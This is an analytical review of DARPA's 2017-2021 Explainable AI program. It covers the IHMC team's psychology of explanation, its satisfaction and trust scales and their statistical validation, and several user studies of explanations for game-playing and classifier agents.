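# The psychology of explanation in DARPA's Explainable AI program, and the program's 2021 retrospective

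## The program and its research on how people explain things

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to AI systems meant to give people reasons for their outputs, and to the research field that builds and tests them. Much of the field's early momentum came from one US military research program. Between 2017 and 2021, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded eleven teams to build such systems and a twelfth to study what makes an explanation effective for the person receiving it.

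DARPA thought AI had become hard to explain because of its own success. Early AI programs reasoned by logic over symbols that a person could more or less read, so a list of a program's steps served as a rough explanation. In its 2016 call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, DARPA judged those programs too expensive to build and too brittle for the real world. Machine learning worked much better, but people cannot easily read the internal form in which a model stores what it has learned. DARPA expected the most accurate methods to be the hardest to explain, and wanted a range of new methods that gave up less accuracy for the same gain in clarity.

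The program's end user was someone who has to act on a system's output. One of DARPA's examples was an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from an algorithm that sifts large amounts of data and raises many false alarms. The other was a test operator who must decide how to use an autonomous vehicle on later missions. Gunning (2016), the program's manager, listed such a user's questions in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, his slides for briefing prospective bidders. They included "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?"

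The call for proposals set up two technical areas, explainable systems and the psychology of explanation, and left evaluation to the government. The Naval Research Laboratory did the evaluation, which later accounts, such as the program's toolkit site, XAITK, list as a third area. Work began in May 2017. Gunning and Aha's 2019 overview in AI Magazine, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, lists five developer teams working on data analysis, three on autonomous systems and three on both. Readers often confuse this overview with the program's retrospective, which Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) wrote for Applied AI Letters as the program ended.

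The psychology team worked from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC). William Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research* lists its members as Clancey himself, Robert Hoffman of IHMC, Gary Klein of the firm MacroCognition and Shane Mueller of Michigan Technological University. DARPA gave the team a year to summarize the psychological theories of explanation and two years to turn them into a computational model, a program that would predict how well a given explanation works. The team was then to validate the model against the developers' test results. It produced descriptive models but never a working computational one.

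### Why the team went to real cases

Klein and Hoffman came from naturalistic decision-making, the study of how experienced people make decisions and make sense of events in real work rather than in simplified laboratory tasks. Garfield, in *Lucidea's Lens*, credits Klein with pioneering the field. One of its main products is the recognition-primed decision model, in which an expert quickly sizes up a situation and immediately thinks of a good course of action, without comparing it with others. An experiment that asks people to choose from a list of options could easily miss this.

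The team suspected that theorists had misjudged how people make decisions because they studied artificial tasks, and that programmers could likewise misjudge how people explain things because they didn't study people at all. Hoffman opened a series of essays in 2017 by asking, among other things, how people explain things, with the aim of informing systems that support decisions in messy and uncertain circumstances. In *Explaining explanation, part 2*, Hoffman, Mueller and Klein (2017) then surveyed the empirical research on causal reasoning. They found that such reasoning takes many forms and serves many purposes, and they blamed a set of myths for the narrower view that philosophers, psychologists and programmers had relied on.

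In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) criticized the typical explainable AI project for starting with an assertion about good explanations, such as that they should be simple, and then building software to implement it, perhaps by mapping a complex network onto a simpler structure. They wrote that nobody shows that the assertion is right or that the software helps anyone. They proposed starting with what is known about users and their work, and choosing algorithms to suit them.

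That seems right as a criticism of untested software, but it is less clear that fieldwork on experts is the best replacement. The fast recognition that Klein described depends on long experience, and an analyst who has read photographs for twenty years is still a beginner with a classifier installed last week. The team largely accepted this. It likened explanation to sensemaking, the slower process of working out what is going on, and described it using what Klein, Hoffman and a colleague had called the Data/Frame model. In this model, a person forms a first account of the situation, called a frame. The person uses the frame to decide which further facts to look for and which facts are odd, and the odd facts may force the person to adjust or discard the frame.

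When someone is trying to understand a machine, the frame is their mental model, which is their understanding of how the system works and what it will do. Mental models of complex systems tend to be incomplete and inconsistent. The team saw the purpose of an explanation as changing the person's mental model.

### What the literature already held

The theory summary that DARPA had ordered grew into a long report, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019). It expands a February 2018 version with nearly 200 more references and a new section on experiments that had tested explaining systems on people. Mueller and colleagues reviewed ideas about what makes a good explanation of an AI system, drawing on the philosophy of science, several branches of psychology, linguistics, research on teamwork and the history of AI. They called the review selective. It compiles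 ideas from many publications, so it can show that an idea recurs in separate fields or that nobody has tested it, but not how much the idea helps.

Some of those ideas conflict with how software designers usually work. The philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers follow shared norms about how much to say. Mueller and colleagues drew on this to warn that people who hear an explanation of something they already understand may conclude that they misunderstood it. A display that explains every output could have the same effect. The review also cites experiments by Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo in which the learner's goals determined what counted as a good explanation, so one explanation probably can't suit all users.

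The developer teams most needed the distinction between local and global explanation. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as why the system flagged a particular photograph, while a global explanation accounts for how the system works in general. DARPA's users wanted answers to both local questions ("why did you do that?") and global ones ("when do you fail?"). In practice the two mix, because people often build a general understanding from particular instances. A little evidence suggests that they affect users differently. In a master's thesis at Michigan Technological University, Lamia Alam, a member of Mueller's group, found that local justifications raised people's immediate satisfaction with decisions, while global explanations affected their final judgments of understanding. Both results concern what users felt they understood, which may differ from what they actually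 understood.

Programs that generated explanations had existed for forty years by then, and Clancey had worked on some of them in the early 1980s. Expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to problems such as medical diagnosis, could describe their goals and strategies in words. Gunning and Aha noted that a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. Users also wanted the reason behind a rule. They had their own goals, which changed as they worked, and they misread explanations in ways that only a dialog could correct.

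Intelligent tutoring systems teach a subject by tracking what a student seems to know. Through the 1970s and most of the 1980s, researchers in that field treated the program's model of the student's knowledge as if it were the student's actual knowledge. An XAI developer who assumes that a user has understood whatever the screen displayed makes much the same mistake. Few XAI projects tried to model the user's understanding at all. The psychology team regretted this, but conceded that robust inference and real dialog were a lot to ask of a project that already had to explain a neural network.

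The most important claim in the review by Mueller and colleagues is that most experiments tacitly leave users to explain the system to themselves. Participants receive some output, such as a highlighted image or a list of factors, and must work out what it implies about the machine. Mueller and colleagues thought this effort could be useful, because Michelene Chi and others had found in 1989 that explaining worked examples to oneself can be an important way to learn. The review therefore favored tasks that make self-explanation visible, such as looking for a system's bugs or predicting its next decision.

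Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found in 2020 that data scientists typically did not use interpretability tools as the designers had intended. In its 2021 principles, the team took this as a sign that the need for self-explanation is paramount. The finding is weaker support than the team suggested, because confusing tools would produce the same behavior.

### Explaining as exploration

The team used the concept of abduction to describe what users do when they explain a system to themselves. Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would account for it. Logicians often write it as a short argument: there are some facts D; hypothesis H would, if true, explain D; no other hypothesis explains D as well; therefore, H is probably true. In this form, abduction is a single step, and an explanation is the statement H.

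Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020), in *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, went back to Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher with whom the concept originated, and argued that he had something longer in mind. They assembled five stages from his scattered writings:

1. A person observes something surprising.
2. The person thinks up one or more possible explanations, using knowledge that goes beyond the facts at hand.
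3. The person judges how plausible each one is, with or without probabilities.
4. The person settles on a preferred explanation.
5. The person extends it to further cases, and stays ready to give it up.

Peirce allowed that a hypothesis can arrive "like a flash", which sounds like Klein's experts, but the later stages still take time. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that no sentence, image or display is an explanation by itself, and that explaining is a usually interactive activity in which the explainer may also ask the learner questions. They thought systems that "spoon feed" explanations to users might have some value, but that it would necessarily be limited.

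A hypothetical case illustrates the difference. An analyst uses a classifier that marks trucks in aerial photographs, and it marks a truck on an empty stretch of road. The system supplies a heat map, a colored overlay on the parts of the image that mattered most to the decision. The color lies along the road surface. This may be an accurate local explanation, but it doesn't help her decide what to do about the next day's photographs.

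She can think of two causes. A shadow on the road may have had the outline of a truck, or the classifier may have learned to respond to roads because nearly all the trucks in its training pictures were on one. She calls up a dozen correct detections and finds a road in every one. This fits the second cause but doesn't prove it, because every picture also contains a truck. So she takes one of the pictures and covers one thing at a time. The label stays when she covers the truck but disappears when she covers only the road. She then looks for pictures of trucks parked in fields and finds that the classifier missed most of them.

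Her working rule is now to check any truck that the system reports on a road, and to put little weight on the result when it finds no truck in a field. This is global knowledge about the system's limits, built from local knowledge of individual cases. The rule could still be wrong. The classifier's training images may not have included a gray patch like the one she laid over the road, and the patch itself could have removed the label, so the photographs of fields are better evidence. If the developers retrain the classifier, she will have to test the rule again.

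Mueller and colleagues describe a contrast of this kind as a small scientific experiment, because if only one thing varies and the result changes, that thing was the cause. Their 2021 principles include a scorecard with eight levels of support that a system can give to a user's self-explanation. From lowest to highest, the levels are no support, heat maps and other highlighted features, examples of success, descriptions of the mechanism, views of the system's reasoning, examples of failure, comparisons, and diagnoses of failures. The analyst started near the bottom with a heat map and got what she needed from the top levels. The team ordered the levels by the complexity of the reasoning they support, but did not claim that a higher level always helps more.

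Several of the other principles follow from the same view of explanation. People look for an explanation when something surprises them, so a system does not need to offer one all the time. Alam's thesis supports this on a small scale. In a simulated diagnosis system, explanations changed users' trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. Explanation is also never finished, because the system and its data may change. Developers should build an explanatory system with instructions, comparisons and a way to try things out, because the raw output of an explanation algorithm is rarely enough on its own.

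The argument is persuasive as a description of what a curious user does, and it agrees with independent work on how people learn. It also offers concrete design advice, that designers should give users tools for discovering when the AI works well and when it works badly, and let them share what they find. Hoffman and colleagues also claimed that their analysis explains why some XAI projects succeed more than others, but they did not compare projects. They based the claim on the observation that most XAI explanations are local and do not help users explore a system's boundaries. Even if this is true, it does not show that exploring those boundaries would have helped.

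Exploration takes time and can lead users to wrong conclusions. The analyst in the example spent a morning on one false alarm, which many people with a queue of alerts would not do. She might also have stopped after the dozen correct detections, confident in a mistaken explanation. The 2021 principles cite the "illusion of explanatory depth", Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil's finding that people overestimate how well they understand complex systems. The team used it to warn that more explanatory material can raise trust without raising understanding. The finding applies equally to explanations that users make up for themselves.

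### Cases and interviews

Peirce's stages describe one person working something out. The team also wanted to know what happens when one person explains something to another, and it collected cases of this during the program. In *Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things*, Klein, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) analyzed 73 cases from archival material, focusing mainly on explanations of complex systems and technologies. They found that, besides offering a statement, the explainer has to take the learner's perspective and knowledge into account and find out whether the learner is satisfied.

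The cases led to two models, one of local explaining, which addresses why a device did something surprising, and one of global explaining, which conveys how the device works. The two overlapped, since many global explanations contained particular instances and many local ones contained a generalization. Klein and colleagues also reported that the cases exposed mistaken beliefs about how explaining happens and what kind of explanation encourages learning.

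Seventy-three real cases are good evidence that a pattern exists, and researchers can use them to correct a theory that leaves out something people regularly do, such as checking whether the listener has followed. But they are poor evidence of what works, because nobody can go back and give the same learner a different explanation. If a learner came away satisfied, the explainer's method may not have been the reason. The literature review can't show what works either, since it gathers other people's ideas and findings and adds no new measurements. Finding out whether an explanation changes what a user knows or does requires comparing users who received it with users who did not.

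After the program ended, the team published interviews that complicate its starting assumptions. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, held structured interviews with 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. Only about half said that they always wanted explanations, or that they needed better ones than they already had. Interviewees needed to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. Some had to understand a system well enough to explain it to someone else. They also needed access to trusted engineers and vendors, which an explanation interface alone does not provide, before they could form a mental model that satisfied them.

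Hoffman and colleagues found these results surprising and attributed them to the different skills and purposes people bring to different roles. All but two of the interviewees had worked in more than one role, so an explanation designed for "the developer" or "the user" may suit the same person one day but not the next. There were only 18 interviewees, though, so half is about nine people, and the team recruited them through professional contacts. Four described themselves as end users, but none of the four had that as their main role at the time. The interviews therefore provide the least evidence about the analysts and operators for whom DARPA had started the program.

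## The model of explanation and the measures built on it

Researchers need measures to compare users who received an explanation with users who did not. In the program's second year, *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presented a simple model of how an explanation affects its user and proposed ways to measure each part of the model.

In the model of explanation, a user first gets some instruction in how to use the system and forms an initial mental model of it. She then receives explanations as she uses the system, and revises her mental model in response. The better the revised mental model, the better she should perform her task and the more appropriately she should trust the system, relying on it when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong.

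Hoffman and colleagues presented each of these links as a hypothesis. An explanation might please a user without changing her understanding of the system. She might also understand it well but do badly because she has too little time to check its output. Researchers who measure only satisfaction and task results can't tell which link failed, so the model is mainly useful as a list of what to measure.

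The first two measures concern the explanation itself. Explanation goodness is how well an explanation meets criteria such as clarity, as judged by researchers who did not build the system. The team's checklist for it has seven yes-or-no statements, one of which is that the explanation is sufficiently detailed. Explanation satisfaction is how well users feel they understand a system after using it. Users rate eight statements from 1 to 5, which cover nearly the same ground as the checklist and differ mainly in who answers them and when.

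Developers can use the goodness checklist before they recruit participants. A workshop paper, *Position* (2020), argued that satisfaction methods are reasonable for one or a few explanations, but that evaluating explanations at scale requires better goodness methods. The team's checklist is only a start. When a researcher answers "yes" to the statement that an explanation helps her understand a classifier, she is reporting her own understanding, and an analyst may need something different from the explanation.

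The team also wrote a curiosity checklist, since people often seek explanations because they are curious. Each time a user asks for an explanation, she ticks her reasons from a list of six, such as wanting to know what the AI will do next or having found its action surprising. Developers could use the answers to choose what to explain, and researchers could use the number of ticks to measure her curiosity. Hoffman and colleagues warned that explanations can also suppress curiosity, by overwhelming people with details or making questions hard to ask. The checklist would probably miss many such cases, because only users who ask for an explanation fill it in.

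### Finding out what a user understands

Researchers cannot observe a user's mental model directly, so they have to give her a task and infer the model from what she says or does. The team collected eleven such tasks from earlier research and described the strengths and weaknesses of each.

In a prediction task, users say what the AI will do with a new case. This is quick, but users can guess correctly or be right for the wrong reason, so the team wanted them to rate their confidence and justify each prediction. In a self-explanation task, users describe in their own words how the system works. Their answers can reveal much more but take longer to analyze. Because self-explanation also aids learning, using this task partway through a study may improve the understanding it is meant to measure.

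In glitch detection, researchers give the user an explanation with planted errors, and the user looks for them. ShadowBox Lite, a short version of a training method that Klein had studied, also starts from a written explanation. The user lists what is right and helpful about it and what is wrong with it, then compares her list with an expert's. Researchers don't have to collect and analyze a full account of her reasoning, but the method may miss some of her beliefs.

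The team illustrated the scoring with a car's cruise control. In the expert's account, a control unit calculates the car's speed from a magnet on the drive shaft, operates a motor that moves the accelerator linkage, and adjusts the engine speed until the cruise control disengages. The team counted ten concepts in this account (such as the car's speed), seven relations (such as "mounted on") and six propositions (such as that the control unit calculates the speed). Researchers can break down a user's account in the same way. They can then estimate how complete the user's mental model is from the share of the expert's items that also appear in the user's account.

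Suppose a driver's account contains five of the concepts, three of the relations and three of the propositions, giving her completeness scores of 50%, 43% and 50%. If she also believes that the cruise control will brake the car on a steep hill, that belief could cause an accident, but it doesn't lower her scores because completeness measures only what she got right. Hoffman and colleagues listed correctness among the qualities of a good mental model, but they did not score it in their example.

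The method also depends on the quality of the expert's account. The account in the example resembles a description of cruise control that the team wrote, for another purpose, as a deliberately bad explanation. Both mention the magnet, the motor on the accelerator linkage and the adjustment of engine speed. A user who had a better idea of how the device works could lose points for differing from the expert's account.

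The team recommended using more than one task, because their results may conflict. It cited a 2002 study by St-Cyr and Burns in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were not better at predicting what it would do.

### Performance and trust

Performance is how well the user and the system do the job together. Researchers can count successful trials in a fixed time, or the trials a user needs to reach a set standard. They can compare the results with those from current practice or from the same system with its explanations turned off. The second comparison shows the effect of explanation more clearly, because a new system may beat current practice simply by being more accurate.

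According to Hoffman and colleagues, a primary hypothesis for XAI is that a measure of performance is also a measure of the user's mental model. If so, researchers could skip the slow work of eliciting mental models. The team suggested testing the hypothesis on 10 to 12 participants in a study, and using performance alone in later studies if the two measures agreed. In a group as small as 12, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to pass the usual test for statistical significance. The team also knew of a counterexample from Berry and Broadbent, who found that people could run a simulated industrial process well with a limited and even incorrect understanding of it.

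The team also suggested checking how readily prospective users adopt a system, which it called perhaps the most powerful and direct test. This suggestion is harder to accept because the team conceded in the same passage that many users may be satisfied with shallow explanations and adopt the system anyway.

To measure trust, the team assembled eight statements, mostly from existing questionnaires, and users again rate each one from 1 to 5. The team objected that earlier researchers had treated trust as a fixed state and measured it once, at the end of an experiment. A skeptical user might come to trust an image classifier after a good explanation, then see it make a mistake no human would make and stop believing any of its labels. Further explanations and more experience might restore her trust to a reasonable level. A single rating at the end would miss these changes, so the team recommended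 asking some of the questions after individual trials and the full set partway through and at the end.

Even repeated ratings show only how much a user trusts the system, not whether that trust is appropriate. One of the eight statements is that the user can count on the tool to be correct all the time. Anyone with an accurate view of an imperfect system should disagree, so a higher score on this item can be a bad sign. To measure appropriate trust, researchers also need to know when the system was right and whether the user relied on it in those cases.

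### Testing the satisfaction scale

The team tested its satisfaction scale in two ways. It first checked content validity, or whether the statements were the right ones. At a DARPA-sponsored meeting of XAI researchers, 35 people rated each of nine draft statements as essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or not necessary. Many were confused by a statement about whether the explanation contained irrelevant details, and the team dropped it. It was the only negative statement, so a user who simply agrees with everything now gets the highest possible score.

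The usual way to summarize such ratings is Charles Lawshe's content validity ratio, from 1975:

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the number of raters and n is the number who call the item essential. The ratio is 1 if all of them do, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. Hoffman and colleagues cited Lawshe but counted "useful" ratings as well as "essential" ones. If 10 of 35 raters call an item essential, 15 call it useful and 10 call it unnecessary, Lawshe's formula gives −0.43, while counting both "essential" and "useful" ratings gives +0.43.

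The team's averages for different groups of raters ran from 0.43 to 0.60, against a critical value of 0.50 that it cited from the literature. It considered this reasonably high agreement given the size of its sample. That judgment has some merit, since critical values fall as the number of raters grows, but those values assume Lawshe's way of counting. If raters had ticked answers at random, two of every three ticks would have been favorable, and the team's method would have given an average of about 0.33, not far below its lower results. Most of the raters also studied or built AI systems, and their idea of a satisfying explanation may differ from a user's.

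The team also reported a Cronbach's alpha of 0.86, which is good for a short questionnaire. Alpha measures how closely people's answers to the different items go together. The reported average correlation between items, 0.71, is hard to reconcile with this alpha, because eight items that correlate so strongly would normally produce an alpha of about 0.95. Whatever its value, alpha can't show that the items measure satisfaction with an explanation rather than something else.

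The second test was whether good explanations would score higher on the scale than bad ones. Experts wrote good explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones give directions. The researchers wrote bad versions, which were sparse and included irrelevant details and some false statements. Eight volunteers, all students or junior researchers at IHMC, rated explanations of both kinds. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large, about 1.5 standard deviations (d = 1.5), but with so few people it was not statistically significant at the usual .05 threshold (p < .08).

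The published figures contain at least two problems. The team reported a test statistic of F(1,6) = .455, which corresponds to a p of about .53. A value of 4.55 would fit the reported p, so a misplaced decimal point is the most likely explanation. The average of 42.75 is harder to explain, because eight items worth at most 5 points each can't add up to more than 40. The volunteers may have used the nine-item draft, or the team may have scored the answers differently.

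The scale looked promising in a very small test, but the explanations in that test differed far more than two competing XAI displays probably would. Hoffman and colleagues' conclusion that the scale is valid therefore seems stronger than the evidence supports.

### Later tests of the scales

The team's journal version, *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), describes the satisfaction scale but omits the earlier validation figures and reports no new ones. It adds a warning that people may say they are satisfied with an explanation when their understanding is piecemeal or flawed.

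Other researchers still use the scale. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) reported an alpha of 0.746 for a German translation, which is lower than the team's figure but adequate. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) used a version with eight statements about how a trained model works. Continuing to use the scale makes results easier to compare, but it doesn't answer the question that the eight volunteers left open.

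The trust scale has fared better. In 2018 the team had argued that the scale must be reliable because its items resembled those in established questionnaires. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, replied that borrowing items does not guarantee a sound scale, and tested it on 1,485 people. Each participant watched a video of a chatbot and a video of an automated vehicle. In one video the AI performed well, and in the other it failed badly. The failing chatbot said, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing vehicle did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian.

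Alpha was .95, and the answers were mostly consistent with the eight items measuring a single thing. Average trust in the chatbot was 3.55 out of 5 when it worked and 1.73 when it failed, and the vehicle's scores were 3.14 and 1.65. This is much stronger evidence than the team ever had for its satisfaction scale. But the participants only watched the systems, and the failures were obvious, so the experiment doesn't show that the scale can detect the smaller changes in trust that an explanation might cause.

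Scharowski and colleagues also pointed out that the scale yields one score from low to high trust, so a low score could mean that a user actively distrusts the system or doesn't know enough to judge it. They suggested that trust and distrust may be separate attitudes that can coexist. For example, someone might trust a chatbot to write poems but distrust its scientific references. The IHMC team had insisted that any measure of trust should detect mistrust and distrust, but only one of the scale's eight statements, "I am wary of the [tool]", is negative.

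### Satisfaction with empty explanations

A more recent experiment tested whether people's satisfaction with an explanation indicates its quality. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start collecting Social Security, the public pension. An online calculator supplied the correct answers. Participants practiced on ten scenarios and saw the correct age after each. A third received no explanation, a third an empty one and a third a useful one. They then took a test of ten more scenarios without help.

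For a single person with a long life expectancy, the empty explanation was that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run, which only restated the answer. The useful one was that people who will live long should file later to increase their monthly payments. A participant could apply that reasoning to a new case.

In the test, people who had received useful explanations missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for those given empty explanations and 2.87 for those given none. The useful group's error was significantly smaller than the empty group's, but not significantly smaller than that of the group given no explanations (p = .073). The useful group also earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than either of the other groups. Empty explanations were no better than none on either measure.

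Yet participants were equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were useful or empty. Shymanski and colleagues concluded that researchers should not rely on satisfaction alone. The conclusion is sensible, but they showed equal satisfaction only with the agent, using three statements, two of which were about enjoying the agent or working with it. They could not show that the groups were equally satisfied with the practice session or found the explanations equally helpful. Participants who received useful explanations gave somewhat higher ratings on both, but the differences were not significant.

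The three statements also differed from the IHMC scale. Shymanski and colleagues described their questions as similar to the team's but more narrowly focused on the feeling of satisfaction. On the team's scale, users rate whether an explanation has enough detail and tells them how to use the system, and they might well rate an empty explanation lower on those points. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with the team's scale. The team had also advised researchers to combine several measures, including tests of users' understanding and performance, so the result does not refute its approach.

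### The computational model

In the program's retrospective, Gunning and colleagues wrote that the computational model DARPA had ordered had proved "a bridge too far".

The arrows in the process model do not specify how much a given explanation changes a user's mental model, or how much a given change in the mental model improves performance. A computer program that implemented the model would need both quantities, along with a formal representation of what each user believes. Other researchers had made some progress on representing beliefs. Hoffman and colleagues mentioned a program by Friedman, Forbus and Sherin that builds and evaluates models from fragmentary and inconsistent information, but chose not to review attempts to generate user models automatically.

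In *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the team also called the diagram "early" and, as a psychological or cognitive model, "deficient", though still useful for identifying what to measure. The team presented it alongside a second diagram, which shows how curious users explain a system to themselves. The second diagram has no fixed series of stages because people can reach an understanding by many different paths and may not know at the start what they need to find out.

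## What the program's user studies found

With no computational model to predict which explanations would work, DARPA depended on user studies, experiments in which people work with a system so that researchers can measure how its explanations affect them. The Naval Research Laboratory, with IHMC's help, prepared a template for the first round. Gunning and Aha listed four conditions under which people would do a task:

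- without explanation, using the new system with its explanations turned off
- with explanation, using the new system while it explains everything it recommends, decides or does
- with partial explanation, using the new system with parts of its explanations removed
- control, using a state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself

The control matters because turning off the explanations does not undo the changes a team made to its model to make it explainable. If an explainable classifier is less accurate than an ordinary one, users might do worse with it even if its explanations help them. The partial condition helps researchers find out which parts of an explanation matter.

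The program held three major evaluations, one in its first phase and two in its second. DARPA had planned for the teams to spend the second phase on two common problems set by the government evaluator. According to Gunning and colleagues, the program dropped this plan because exploring many approaches across many domains soon seemed more valuable. That was reasonable for a research program, but it means nobody can sensibly pool the results. One team measured scores in a video game, while another measured how well doctors could predict an AI system's diagnosis. If one effect looks larger than another, the difference could come from the explanation, the task or the participants.

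For the final year, a Naval Research Laboratory group led by Eric Vorm developed the Explanation Scoring System to rate how well a team had designed its user study. It covered the task and its domain, the explanations and their interface, the users, the hypothesis, the data collection and the analysis. Despite its name, the system did not measure how well an explanation worked, so a careful study that found an explanation useless would deserve a high score.

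About 12,700 people took part in the program's studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked through a study unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Few of these participants are likely to have resembled the analysts and operators DARPA wanted to help.

### Six takeaways

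Matt Turek, who succeeded Gunning as the program's manager in 2019, summarized the studies in six takeaways in his July 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*.

- Users prefer systems that explain their decisions to systems that only give decisions.
- Explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for them to help.
- They help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable in unusual cases.
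- The mental effort of interpreting them can hurt performance.
- Measures can change over time.
- Advisability, a system's ability to take advice from its user and change its behavior accordingly, raises trust significantly beyond what explanations achieve alone.

These are summaries, and Turek gave no effect sizes for them. Gunning and colleagues gave none in the retrospective either. The slides cite a report on the first evaluation, but it dates from May 2019, too early to cover the whole program. Readers who want to know how much explanations helped need to consult the individual studies.

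The takeaway about preference is also easy to overinterpret, since people may prefer a system that explains itself without making better decisions with it. The takeaway about difficulty is partly advice to experimenters, because an explanation can do little to help people who already do a task well alone.

### Four ways to explain a game

For one of the program's more informative comparisons, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues at Oregon State University built a simple strategy game in which an AI agent controls a tank and repeatedly chooses what to attack (*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). The agent had learned from 30,000 practice games through reinforcement learning, in which a program uses rewards to improve its choices.

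The agent estimated the value of each action by adding up six predictions:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Here s is the state of the game, a is an action, and each term on the right is the future reward the agent predicts from one source, such as destroying enemy forts or damaging friendly ones. The agent takes the action with the highest total. Suppose it predicts that attacking a large fort will earn 150 points from enemy forts and −90 from damage to friendly ones, for a total of 60. If the figures for a small fort are 100 and −20, the total is 80, so the agent attacks the small fort. One kind of explanation showed these components as bars so that a user could see the trade-off.

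The other kind was saliency maps, which highlight the objects that most affected a prediction. The researchers made them by altering one object at a time, such as turning an enemy into a friend, and recording how much the agent's prediction changed.

The 124 participants came from the university, and none majored in computer science or had taken an AI course. Depending on their session, they saw the maps alone, the bars alone, both, or no explanations. This design resembles the program's template without the control system. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack and then saw what it did, along with any explanation. At the end, they described in writing how the agent worked.

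Only the group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with none. Its members also reported disproportionately high mental effort, and in some situations they predicted the agent's next move worse than every other group. The bars helped more with prediction than the maps did, but results varied greatly between decisions, and no group clearly improved with practice. These results support Turek's point about mental effort and illustrate why IHMC had advised researchers to use more than one test of a mental model.

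The scoring of the descriptions could penalize accurate ones. Participants earned most of their points for stating four principles that the designers wanted the agent to follow, such as attacking enemies rather than friends. If the agent had not fully learned one of them, a participant who noticed this could have scored lower than one who assumed that the agent behaved sensibly.

### Giving users a procedure

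Dodge, Anderson and colleagues summarized the team's later work in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*. They suggested that people might struggle to form a coherent picture of the agent because the agent had no coherent picture of its world. They built a second agent, for a custom game based on StarCraft II, that predicts how the game will develop and searches a tree of possible moves. Users could look through part of the tree.

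The team gave 11 students these explanations and another 11 a version without the predicted future. The first group made 48 statements about the agent's reasoning that drew on the explanations, compared with 20 in the second. The difference is encouraging, but a larger explanation gives people more to talk about, and the count included remarks that the explanation was confusing.

The team then noticed that participants were spending effort working out how to use the explanations, so it adapted the after-action review, a debriefing method the US Army devised in the 1970s. In the AI version, a facilitator first explains the domain and the agent's goal. For each decision or short run of decisions, the user says what should happen, watches what does happen, explains why it happened and records what she has learned. At the end, she draws general conclusions about the agent.

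Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, tested this method with people who knew strategy games but not AI. All participants used the same explanations to look for flaws in the agent's reasoning, but only one group followed the review procedure. Its members filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 in the other group (p < .0001). A larger share of their reports were correct, which suggests they weren't just guessing more. They also found significantly more of the ten known flaws and, on average, were almost six times as likely to find any particular flaw.

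This is one of the program's clearest results about what users can do, rather than what they feel. It also fits IHMC's view that explaining is an activity, not a display. Both groups had explanations, so the result shows the value of the procedure rather than of explanations themselves. The team also did not separately test the step it thought especially important, asking users to commit to a prediction before they see the agent's action.

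Frandzel (2022), in *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks*, reported that reviewers had widely varying success when they explored the agent in their own way. This complicates IHMC's advice to give users tools for exploring, because some people evidently need to be told how to explore.

### Agents with nothing to explain

Charles River Analytics, a Massachusetts company, found a more basic obstacle. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that the team trained to play Amidar, an Atari game in which a player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent usually finished all or most of the first level and seemed to dodge enemies at the last moment. The team wanted to generate explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy", which imply that the agent would have gone elsewhere if the enemy had not been there.

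The explanations didn't make sense, and after much debugging the team began to suspect that the agent was the problem. The team removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited and moved the player to new positions. The agent's score fell sharply each time, even when the change should have made the game no harder. Druce and colleagues concluded that the agent had memorized good actions for familiar situations without learning any general rule. They compared it to an actor who leaves the room because the script says so and has no idea what he would do in a different scene.

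An observer could easily have written a satisfying but false account of this agent's tactics, and a satisfaction questionnaire would not have revealed the error. The team found it by intervening in the game, much as the analyst in the earlier example covered parts of a photograph.

The team moved to StarCraft II for its main user study. Players defended a base with two groups of five marines and could hand one group to an AI helper. The team had deliberately made the helper fail in about a third of the attacks. For instance, one rule made it stop shooting whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had an odd number of marines. Players played alone, then with the helper, and then with the helper again after a guided session with its explanations.

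Participants understood the helper better and scored higher after receiving the explanations. The team found no significant improvement before then. Participants learned when to use the helper, and some also learned to position their own marines to lure enemies out of the quadrant where it failed. This agrees with Turek's takeaway that explanations are most useful when the AI is wrong.

In this account, Druce and colleagues did not state the number of participants or the size of the gains. Participants always received the explanations last, so practice may also have contributed to the gains. The planted failures followed short rules that an explanation could convey, unlike the Amidar agent's failures. The study therefore shows that people can use a simple, true explanation when one exists.

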